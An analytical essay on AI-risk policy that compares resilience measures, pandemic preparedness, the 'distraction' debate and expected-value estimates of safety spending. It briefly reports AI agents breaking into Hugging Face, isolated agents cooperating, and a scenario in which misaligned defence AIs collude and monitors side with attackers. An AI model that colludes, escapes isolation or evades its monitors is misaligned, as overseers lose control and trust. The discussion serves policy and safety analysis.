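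People can also set targets for building a capacity before they know what they will need it for. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body convened by WHO and the World Bank, set several in *A World at Risk* (2019). It wanted the United Nations to hold at least two system-wide exercises, including one simulating the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen. It also wanted the 59 countries that already had national plans to appoint a coordinator, and governments to supply an emergency fund with $100 million a year. An outsider could check each of these without knowing which pathogen would come. All were due by September 2020, when COVID-19 had already been spreading for months.

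A capacity can also go unused. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, but according to *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, 2024), many officials didn't respond because they took the declaration's acronym, PHEIC, for a piece of bureaucracy. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, who chaired the Independent Panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, also complain that it is still hard to tell which countries are prepared, partly because countries mostly assess themselves.

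Someone preparing for an unknown danger from AI knows less about it than someone preparing for Disease X. Disease X will infect people, spread by one of a few routes, and have genes that a laboratory can read. An unfamiliar AI danger might share nothing with earlier ones except its victims, who would still depend on electricity, hospitals, banks and each other. That suggests starting with ways to keep these sources of support working, whatever goes wrong.

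### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, from Marchant and Stevens. Marchant and Stevens contrast resilience with risk analysis and precaution, which try to deal with a technology's dangers beforehand, and with liability, which makes somebody pay afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are hard to establish before people use it. Liability works better, but a court may not be able to tell what caused the harm.

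Resilience still requires work in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a shock from the harm that may follow it. If thieves steal the weights of a powerful model, the theft is a shock, but it harms nobody outside the company until somebody uses the model to do damage. A resilient society makes it less likely that the shock will lead to harm, and limits the harm if it does.

A hospital's computers might fail because criminals attacked them, an AI agent broke in during a badly isolated test, or a river flooded the basement. In each case, the staff need paper records, a stock of drugs and someone with authority to cancel routine operations. A health ministry could therefore set a precise requirement without naming a cause. For example, it could require every hospital to be able to run its emergency department for 48 hours without a network, and test this without warning.

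Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society generally | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Should still help |
| Building knowledge and institutions | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules | Should still help |
| Warning and defence | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Should still help |
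| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Might make the system harder to control |

They describe every group except the last as "no regret", meaning that the measures will help whatever AI becomes. The measures still cost money that might be better spent elsewhere. Protecting a free press is worthwhile, but as preparation for superintelligence it is nearly as vague as a call to be careful. A government could also relabel almost anything it already does as resilience. Critics who want focus should ask for specific requirements like the hospital's 48 hours, with a deadline and an inspector to check that they are met.

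Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pursue the measures that spread AI, but cautiously, and to stay ready to change course. That readiness helps less when a measure is hard to reverse. Legislators can merge two regulators a year after separating them, but nobody can recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute takes examples from computer security. When the internet was young, programs called worms spread from machine to machine and did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs. Governments didn't respond by restricting computers. Tools that found flaws far faster than any person could were free to everyone,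 and defenders benefited because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are still badly defended. They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses there as well as in technology companies.

Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text, as well as information. Governments can therefore improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, keep track of dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps, whether or not attackers use AI.

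Both examples specify the kind of attack, though not its cause. People learned to stop worms after worms had done damage, and they can screen orders because they know what a dangerous order looks like. A society facing a wholly new danger would have to rely more on general abilities, such as noticing trouble early and deciding quickly how to respond.

### Improving the people who decide

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their list of challenges is incomplete, and that most of the technologies that matter might be ones nobody has imagined. In their thought experiment, a century of progress is squeezed into the decade after 1925, and even someone trying hard to predict the main challenges would have missed many of them. New ideas are even harder to foresee than new machines. AI might lead to breakthroughs on questions that people know they don't understand, such as consciousness or the foundations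 of ethics, and these could change which problems seem important.

To prepare for such surprises, they recommend taking specific measures that seem good across many possible futures, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" test. They also recommend improving decision-making in general, since better decisions help with almost any challenge.

Some of their proposals are quite mundane, and a legislator can already estimate what they would cost. When they wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models, though the public could. Governments could change their purchasing rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements and train staff before an emergency. They could also pay more for technical experts and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack a formal qualification.

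MacAskill and Moorhouse also hope for AI that checks arguments, makes forecasts and advises politicians. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, but such a program may also be able to talk people into false beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that fear of such persuasion could make people distrust good advice too. Politicians may also prefer an AI that flatters them, since many already choose human advisers for their loyalty.

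Better judgement is harder to measure than a hospital's supply of drugs. One partial test would be to record officials' forecasts and score them later. Another would be to give a crisis team an invented emergency it hadn't rehearsed and time how long its members took to find out what was happening and who could act. Doing well wouldn't prove that the team would do well in a real emergency, but doing badly would be informative.

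A superintelligent AI might handle unforeseen problems much better than we can, which could be a reason to concentrate on making it safe and leave the rest to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point, for example, in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. But some problems will arrive too early for AI to help, and it can help with others only if people are willing to use its advice. They say much of the preparation for unforeseen dangers would waste little if the dangers never arrived, and they compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison fits staff training better than some of their larger proposals, such as slowing the development of AI.

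### When the defenders' AI can't be trusted

The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about many measures, but not about spreading AI widely. Its forecasters are surprised by the claim that governments could respond better to an emergency when more AI is beyond their control. They ask whether it would be easier for a government to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack if there were a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies.

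A government can command a few banks more easily than many, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with what happens when something important breaks. In the 2000s, so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a worm written for one could infect a great many others. A flaw in a single AI model could likewise affect every product built on it. Variety limits the damage from one failure. Whether that matters more than making it easy for a government to give orders depends on the emergency, so "resilience" alone can't settle how widely people should share AI.

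The AI Futures Project's other, more serious objection is that defence with AI assumes the defender's AI is on the defender's side. The forecasters argue that there is no defence if both sides' systems are misaligned. In one of their scenarios, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. The forecasters accept that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned, but they fear that all of them could be.

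Suppose a power company uses two AI monitors, each of which misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one attack in a hundred. If both monitors run on the same model and share its flaws, they may miss the same one in ten, in which case the second adds nothing. Monitors that cooperated with the attacker would be worse than having no monitors. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents cooperated in July 2026, but that falls far short of two national defence systems making a secret agreement.

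The forecasters also doubt that ordinary computer security is a good model. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but Mossad will get in regardless. The CIA faces opponents of that kind, so it has to keep checking whether its employees are Russian spies even if its computers are secure. The forecasters think a superintelligent adversary would be more like Mossad, and that people should therefore put more effort into making sure it doesn't want to attack them.

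This objection is strongest against plans that hand defence over to AI. Measures that don't use AI, such as paper hospital records and hand-operated valves, could keep people alive during a failure that affected every AI system at once, though they wouldn't necessarily restore human control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would probably stop many amateurs, but it might not stop a system that could impersonate a respectable laboratory. Resilience is therefore much better supported as a defence against accidents and human attackers than against a superintelligence trying to defeat it.

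### A danger that people did name

Pandemics suggest that a danger can be well described and still not get the attention it deserves, though critics who ask for named risks seem to expect otherwise. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. It gave no date or probability, but it named the harm, explained how travel and crowded cities would spread the disease, and listed what governments should do.

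Preparing for a pandemic looked cheap. Estimates at the time put the cost of an acceptable level of preparedness at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* gives an average of $1.69, or about $13 billion a year if applied worldwide. In the same year, according to Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, donors spent $374 million on pandemic preparedness, less than 1% of their total aid.

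The warning wasn't new either. The board had reviewed the recommendations earlier panels made after the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. It described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments hurry to act during an outbreak and forget about it afterwards. A background paper by the secretariat of the Independent Panel (2021) found that all the previous panels it examined had identified similar gaps.

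COVID-19 has killed 7 million people by official counts, and more than 28 million by an estimate of excess deaths that Clark and Johnson Sirleaf cite. The monitoring board found in 2020 that the world had spent $11 trillion on its response and would lose another $10 trillion, according to the campaign group Global Citizen. By then, the board's co-chair was asking for an extra $5 per person per year, several times the earlier figure. That is about $39 billion a year, and spending as much as the pandemic cost would take more than 500 years at that rate.

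Estimates have stayed in this range. *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness*, which WHO and the World Bank prepared for the G20, puts the total need at $31.1 billion a year, or about $4 per person. *Closing the Deal* (2026), from the REPPARE research project at the University of Leeds, notes that a G20 panel asked for at least $34 billion more a year and promised a return of 300 to one. Taken literally, that would mean preventing about $10 trillion of losses every year, or half the cost of COVID-19, which is hard to believe. But a much lower return would still justify the spending. Spending $39 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented a tenth of the losses from a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 and such a pandemic came at least once in about 50 years, even without counting the lives saved.

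COVID-19 did not end the neglect of pandemic preparedness. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that institutions had failed to protect people and would fail again unless they changed. A year later, a follow-up report described in Cyprus Mail's *World in no better place to fight pandemics than before Covid* (2022) warned that interest was already fading. In 2024 Clark and Johnson Sirleaf found some progress, including stronger international health rules, but judged the world still unprepared to stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic. They wanted another $10–15 billion a year in international funding for poorer countries alone.

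Politicians have understandable reasons for neglecting a danger like this. Preventing an outbreak gives them less to show voters than providing relief during a disaster. Much of the benefit also goes to other countries, and the countries with the largest gaps in preparedness have the least money to fill them. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience requires cooperation among legislators who provide money, agencies that share information, and hospitals and businesses that act on it. They think this is especially difficult in the United States, where so many people can block decisions that governing by presidential order starts to look attractive.

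The year-2000 problem was also a named danger with a known remedy, but it turned out differently. Companies knew when their own programs would fail, and they would bear much of the loss themselves. Nobody knows when a pandemic will start, and most of its victims have no connection with whoever failed to prepare. Superintelligence looks more like a pandemic in both respects, so a ministry might ignore even a complete threat model with costed measures.

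Proposals should still be specific, because without specific targets nobody could have shown how little governments had done about pandemics. But a critic who blames the neglect of superintelligence on a lack of detail has to explain why detailed proposals achieved so little for pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor would be glad if fear of terrorists using AI finally made governments invest in pandemic prevention. However, their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns against treating old dangers as AI problems and favouring remedies aimed only at AI.

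To keep preparation going after the panic fades, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf want every government to pay into the Pandemic Fund, an existing international fund, by a formula based on its ability to pay, so that funding doesn't depend on how worried donors are that year. Sponsors of a plan to prepare for AI could likewise state who will pay for it in its fifth year, even if nothing has gone wrong by then and a new minister wants to cut spending.

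## Checking whether superintelligence takes attention from present harms

Some critics make the distraction argument, which holds that attention to future AI catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms.

The claim that superintelligence takes attention from present harms has three parts: people have limited attention, warnings about superintelligence take some of it, and legislators, funders and companies therefore do less about present harms. The argument fails if any part is false. For example, if a front-page story about superintelligence replaces one about a football manager, it takes some of the readers' limited attention, but people harmed by AI are no worse off.

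### How critics make the argument

The best-known argument that superintelligence takes attention from present harms is Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors thought that talk of an all-powerful machine made countries compete to build one, which encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulating the industry. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial appeared three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when warnings about loss of control relied more on theory.

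In a paper for AlgorithmWatch, Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp blame a method of calculation used by some people who worry about extinction, who multiply the chance of preventing it by the number of future lives at stake. Under this method, a measure with a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion future people counts as saving ten million, so it outranks a measure that would certainly help a million people today. They accept that research on present risks and research on future risks could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always puts extinction first.

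They have a point about the method, but many warnings about superintelligence don't depend on it. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years is worried about people who are already alive.

Loi and colleagues also look at funding and staffing. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to a legislator, but it doesn't show what Heinrich would have worked on otherwise.

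In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan argues that attention, resources and even regulation increasingly go to a theoretical machine rather than to people like the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm directs. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest requirements on developers of the largest models. He also cites the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks, and says that young researchers choose their subjects according to where the money is.

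The executive order is weaker evidence than it seems, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending its duties on large models nearly a year before the essay appeared. The British taskforce is a better example, because a government chose to set up a body for extreme risks. But to show that this distracted from present harms, O'Sullivan would also need to show that the government would otherwise have spent the money on people like the warehouse worker.

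### What the argument needs in order to succeed

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the popular argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They find four effects that critics attribute to such talk. For each, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
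|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence that it does | Not necessarily, since money could go to both |
| Executives dominate the debate and push for self-regulation | Partly | Probably not, since they were already powerful | It could |
| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | There is little evidence | Probably not | To some extent, if they played down present harms |
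| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not, as of 2024 | The evidence suggests not | It could in principle |

On investment, they note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and frightened people. On executives, they point out that the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates too, usually by minimising the dangers of their products. Steering the debate towards extinction would also be risky for a company that wanted to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to ask for more of it.

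Companies can't easily ignore present harms either, because those harms damage their brands. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate and biased images, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the images "unacceptable".

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although they allow for some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning the training data, which may do nothing to prevent loss of control. They are right that critics have to show that talk of extinction causes people to neglect present harms, not just that the two occur together. But a lack of evidence for this effect is not evidence that there is none.

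Their evidence about politicians is also out of date. They observed that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The next year he signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, and members of Congress have since proposed banning superintelligence. Politicians now write laws about future AI, but these examples don't show whether they neglect present harms as a result.

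The four effects also leave out where money and careers go, a main concern of O'Sullivan and of Loi and colleagues. Swoboda and colleagues mention only briefly that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving money. A foundation with a fixed budget could move a grant from bias to alignment without any of the four effects occurring.

### Is there a fixed amount of attention?

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes two ways that warnings about extinction could affect attention to other dangers of AI, such as bias. If people give a fixed amount of attention to the dangers of AI, any attention to extinction leaves less for bias. But the warnings might also make people pay more attention to AI in general, and some of that attention could go to bias.

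Suppose newspapers print 100 stories a month about the dangers of AI, 80 of them about present harms. After a dramatic warning, they print 150, with 60 about extinction and 90 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%. A campaigner against biased software could honestly say that extinction was crowding out present harms, even though newspapers were printing more stories about them than before.

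Häggström reports early evidence that attention to extinction risk also increased attention to AI ethics. Interest in extinction risk surged in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two open letters, and AI ethics seems to have gained attention and resources during the rest of that year. He says many other things could explain this. GPT-4 itself probably made people more interested in every aspect of AI. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety were more supportive of work on AI ethics. Häggström, who discloses that his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, considers none of this conclusive.

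He adds that calls for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. But people with more to lose from a shift in attention would naturally complain more, so this doesn't show that they are wrong.

Calling the future danger a "distraction" also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. If a superintelligence were likely to kill everyone, people who focused on it would be responding to a danger, even if some other cause suffered. Häggström therefore thinks it is more important to find out whether the danger is real.

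### Experiments with headlines

The most direct test of the argument's effect on ordinary people is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

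Each experiment had four main groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about the benefits of AI. The fourth group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

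The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and everything else from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Study 1 (February) | Study 2 (May) | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Up 0.28 | Not asked | Up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Up 0.18 | Not asked | Up 0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not asked | Up 0.36, could be chance | Up 0.07, could be chance |
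| Impact of immediate harm | Not asked | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, could be chance |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. If none of the 69 effects existed, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four apparent effects by chance.

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. After the adjustment, this result only narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, so it would be hard to dismiss on its own. But it didn't recur in the larger Study 3. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 fairly convincingly rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. However, all its participants were American, so the study didn't test whether British readers react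 differently.

The headlines about extinction also didn't change which harms worried people most. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the experiments as refuting the whole argument, which they can't do because the participants didn't have to give anything up. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses at 9 out of 10, but an editor has limited space on the front page, and a foundation with $10 million to give has to divide it between causes.

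The comparison with people who saw no headlines also can't show whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present harms. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about a biased hiring program. Participants read only five headlines in one sitting, so the study reveals little about the effect of months of coverage. They were also members of the public who take online surveys, not legislators, funders or editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise accepts the result for individuals but describes the effects on institutions as an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

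Warnings about extinction may also not have attracted much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that they had not produced sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Public concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. A resignation ten months later made that conclusion seem less certain.

### The Coxon resignation

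Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026. According to Prospect, he wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight.

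Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the episode in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology. They write that the summer's attacks by AI agents produced only a few headlines, "orders of magnitude" less coverage than Coxon later received, though this is their impression and they did not count articles. They blame a media environment that favours extinction over better-grounded concerns. Hacks are in the news every day, and the attack on Hugging Face did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction is frightening. The public was also learning that many AI executives consider a catastrophe quite likely and keep racing anyway.

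There were also practical reasons. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, says that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, which has a huge audience. Interconnects argues that earlier warnings had failed to catch on, but that the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's results in mathematics had since made people outside the industry wonder whether they should care about AI.

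The episode supports the claim that newsrooms give more space to extinction than to a computer break-in. But Coxon can't have caused the original neglect of the break-in, because Hugging Face disclosed it in July and he resigned in September. If Interconnects is right, the break-in helped his warning spread. Some people who fear superintelligence had already wanted more coverage of the break-in. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, another LessWrong post, calls it a "warning shot" and complains that the mainstream media don't know what matters.

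A security incident also isn't the kind of harm most proponents of the distraction argument have in mind. To test their claim, someone could count stories about discrimination, fraud and surveillance in the same newspapers for some months before and after the resignation. A fall would be evidence of distraction, unless something else, such as an election, had caused it.

Prospect's article suggests that the number of stories may be only part of the problem. It includes two complaints that a count of headlines would miss. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat people inside the industry as experts, whether they praise AI or fear it, and put critics in the "sceptics box". A newspaper could print as many stories about biased software as before and still ask only AI companies what to do about it. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries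 that regulating "a future fantasy" makes people lose sight of who holds power now.

Heavy coverage of AI also does not mean that it dominates public opinion. When Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country, only about half a percent name AI or advances in technology, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They think most of these respondents have something fairly ordinary in mind, such as a data centre near their home. Many more people say that AI worries them when a pollster asks about it directly, but few rank it above other problems.

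Few people name AI when Gallup asks about the country's problems, so superintelligence can hardly have displaced present harms as the public's main worry. The figure probably understates concern about present harms, because someone who has lost a job to AI may answer "unemployment". It also doesn't measure the concerns of legislators and funders, who may follow newspapers more closely than Gallup polls.

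### Counting researchers, money and laws

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they asked for more funding for research that treats AI as a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replied in mid-2025 that the claim about safety research was false, because papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences.

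The two sides are partly counting different things. Research on harmful capabilities includes work on misuse, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which is neither fairness research nor misalignment research. The AI Futures Project also doesn't explain the method used to sort the papers. In the same essay, its forecasters say they dislike measuring AI progress by the number of papers because that number is too easy to game.

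They also claim that Microsoft alone has more researchers working on bias, privacy and fairness than all companies together have working on existential risk or alignment. Microsoft reported more than 400 people in its responsible AI division in 2024. For existential risk and alignment, the forecasters used a late 2022 estimate of 300 people worldwide and a projection of 500 by 2025. They assumed that a quarter of the 500 would work for companies, which gives 125.

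As a check, they looked at OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which had 25 members. If that was 10% to 20% of all corporate alignment researchers, the total would be 125 to 250. But that percentage is a guess too, and some of Microsoft's 400 may have worked on other things. Even so, the number of corporate alignment researchers would have to be more than three times the forecasters' estimate to change the result of the comparison.

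It may have come much closer to that since. By late 2026, Anthropic was moving more than 100 of its staff to safety work, nearly as many people as the forecasters had estimated for all companies combined. Not all of them will study misalignment, but the old figure is no longer a reliable estimate of the field's size.

Present harms may have had far more papers and corporate staff, while existential risk had more money from philanthropists. The $336 million that Loi and colleagues report came from Open Philanthropy alone, whereas ten American foundations together promised more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's current harms. Each side tends to cite the measure on which its concern looks neglected. Both sums are small compared with investment in AI itself. Even if Open Philanthropy had spent its $336 million in a single year, that would have been only about 1.3% of the $25.2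 billion that went into generative AI.

Laws are also hard to count. Narayanan and Kapoor mention 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024. The AI Futures Project suspects that this count includes any bill that mentions AI, such as an education budget with a little money for teaching about AI. It says that the great majority concern problems like bias, privacy and child pornography, and that no law had been passed against catastrophic misalignment. That changed later in 2025, when California adopted SB 53, which covers models that escape their developers' control. But laws about present harms still seem far more common.

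None of these counts shows whether one field has displaced another, because that depends on how many papers the field would have produced otherwise. Suppose researchers publish 900 papers on fairness and 10 on misalignment one year, and 1,000 and 100 a few years later. Fairness research has grown, but it has still lost 200 papers if researchers would have published 1,200 without the interest in misalignment, and none if they would have published 1,000 anyway.

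The distraction argument therefore needs evidence about decisions, such as a foundation that ends a fairness programme to pay for alignment research, or researchers who change subjects because the grants have moved. Decisions can also count against it. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. This example covers only one funder and one recipient, but collecting enough records like it could settle the matter.

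Legislators can check their records for hearings on present harms that were cancelled to make time for superintelligence. Cancelling a hearing on facial recognition for this reason, for example, would be direct evidence of displacement. If the committee kept that hearing and added one on superintelligence, people who argue that superintelligence is a distraction would need evidence from elsewhere.

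## Dividing effort between future and present harms

A government with $1 billion to spend on AI can't spend it twice, whatever the newspapers choose to print. Economists often compare the options by expected value, which is the size of a gain multiplied by its probability. For a measure against a future catastrophe, the calculation is:

net benefit = p × r × L − C

Here p is the chance of the harm if nobody takes the measure, and r is the share of that chance the measure removes. L is the loss if the harm happens. C is the cost, including the good the government would have done by spending the money on present harms instead.

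Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. If a $1 billion measure removes 1% of the danger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.99%. The expected gain is 1% × 1% × $100 trillion, or $10 billion, which is ten times the cost. If the measure removes only 0.05% of the danger, the expected gain is $0.5 billion, or half the cost. The measure breaks even if it removes 0.1% of the danger.

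A measure has to meet a higher standard if the same money could reduce present harms. If $1 billion could instead save the victims of AI-assisted fraud $4 billion, then C is $4 billion, and the measure has to remove at least 0.4% of the danger. A measure that removes 1% still passes. But the second billion spent in either field will probably achieve less than the first, because a sensible funder starts with the best projects. It is therefore usually better to split a budget so that the last million dollars does as much good in one field as in the other.

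### Why r needs a named measure

People can have an opinion about p without knowing of any remedy, but they need a specific remedy in mind to have one about r. "Preparing for superintelligence" could mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban, and each would remove a different share of the danger.

Once somebody names a measure, a threat model helps break r into parts. Suppose a law requires outsiders to test each new model before a company uses it for research. Its sponsors might guess that 20% of the danger comes from flaws the tests are meant to find, that the tests would catch 25% of those flaws, and that companies responsible for 40% of the danger would obey. Then r is 20% × 25% × 40%, or 2%. All three figures are guesses, but a critic can now dispute each one. If the critic shows that the tests would catch only 1% of the flaws, r falls to 0.08% and the measure is no longer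 worth its cost, even at $1 billion.

A badly chosen measure can make r negative. If the tests reassured companies so much that they neglected other safeguards, the chance of catastrophe might rise from 1% to 1.02%. The government would then have spent $1 billion and caused an expected loss of $20 billion. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the effects of AI policies are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". A high estimate of p therefore doesn't justify any particular measure, because it increases the damage from a bad measure as much as the benefit of a good one.

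*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of a regulator requiring a laboratory to move some of its computing power from customers to safety research. The laboratory starts by giving 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The shift is largest early on, when the resulting knowledge can protect people for longest. Customers lose about two months' worth of service over an 18-month period of very rapid progress. In the model, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

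The same measure gives an r of 32% in the first case and 44% in the second. A 75% danger is like tossing two coins and dying if either lands tails. Taking away one coin halves the number of tosses, but the danger falls only to 50%. So r can depend on p, and it may be wrong to multiply one person's estimate of the danger by another's estimate of what a measure would achieve.

The loss also depends on where the computing power comes from. If it came from capability research instead, customers would keep their present service but wait longer for better models, and Gan finds that either source can result in the smaller loss. Gan presents the results as a scenario based on judgements about risk, not as an estimate of the real probability of catastrophe. They show what a legislator could ask a measure's sponsors to supply, but they are weak evidence that this measure would cut the danger by a third.

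### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out how much a whole society should spend, starting from COVID-19. Americans faced a death risk of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of a year's GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to give up for COVID-19.

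American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a fixed period, and those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

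s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

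Jones's full calculation depends on how the risk responds to larger sums. He assumes an initial risk of 1%, of which spending can remove at most half. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, spending another year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it, and so on. In his calculation, the danger comes after ten years, and he gives no weight to future generations.

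The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This spending totals 1.58 years of GDP, removes two thirds of the removable risk, and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
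| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
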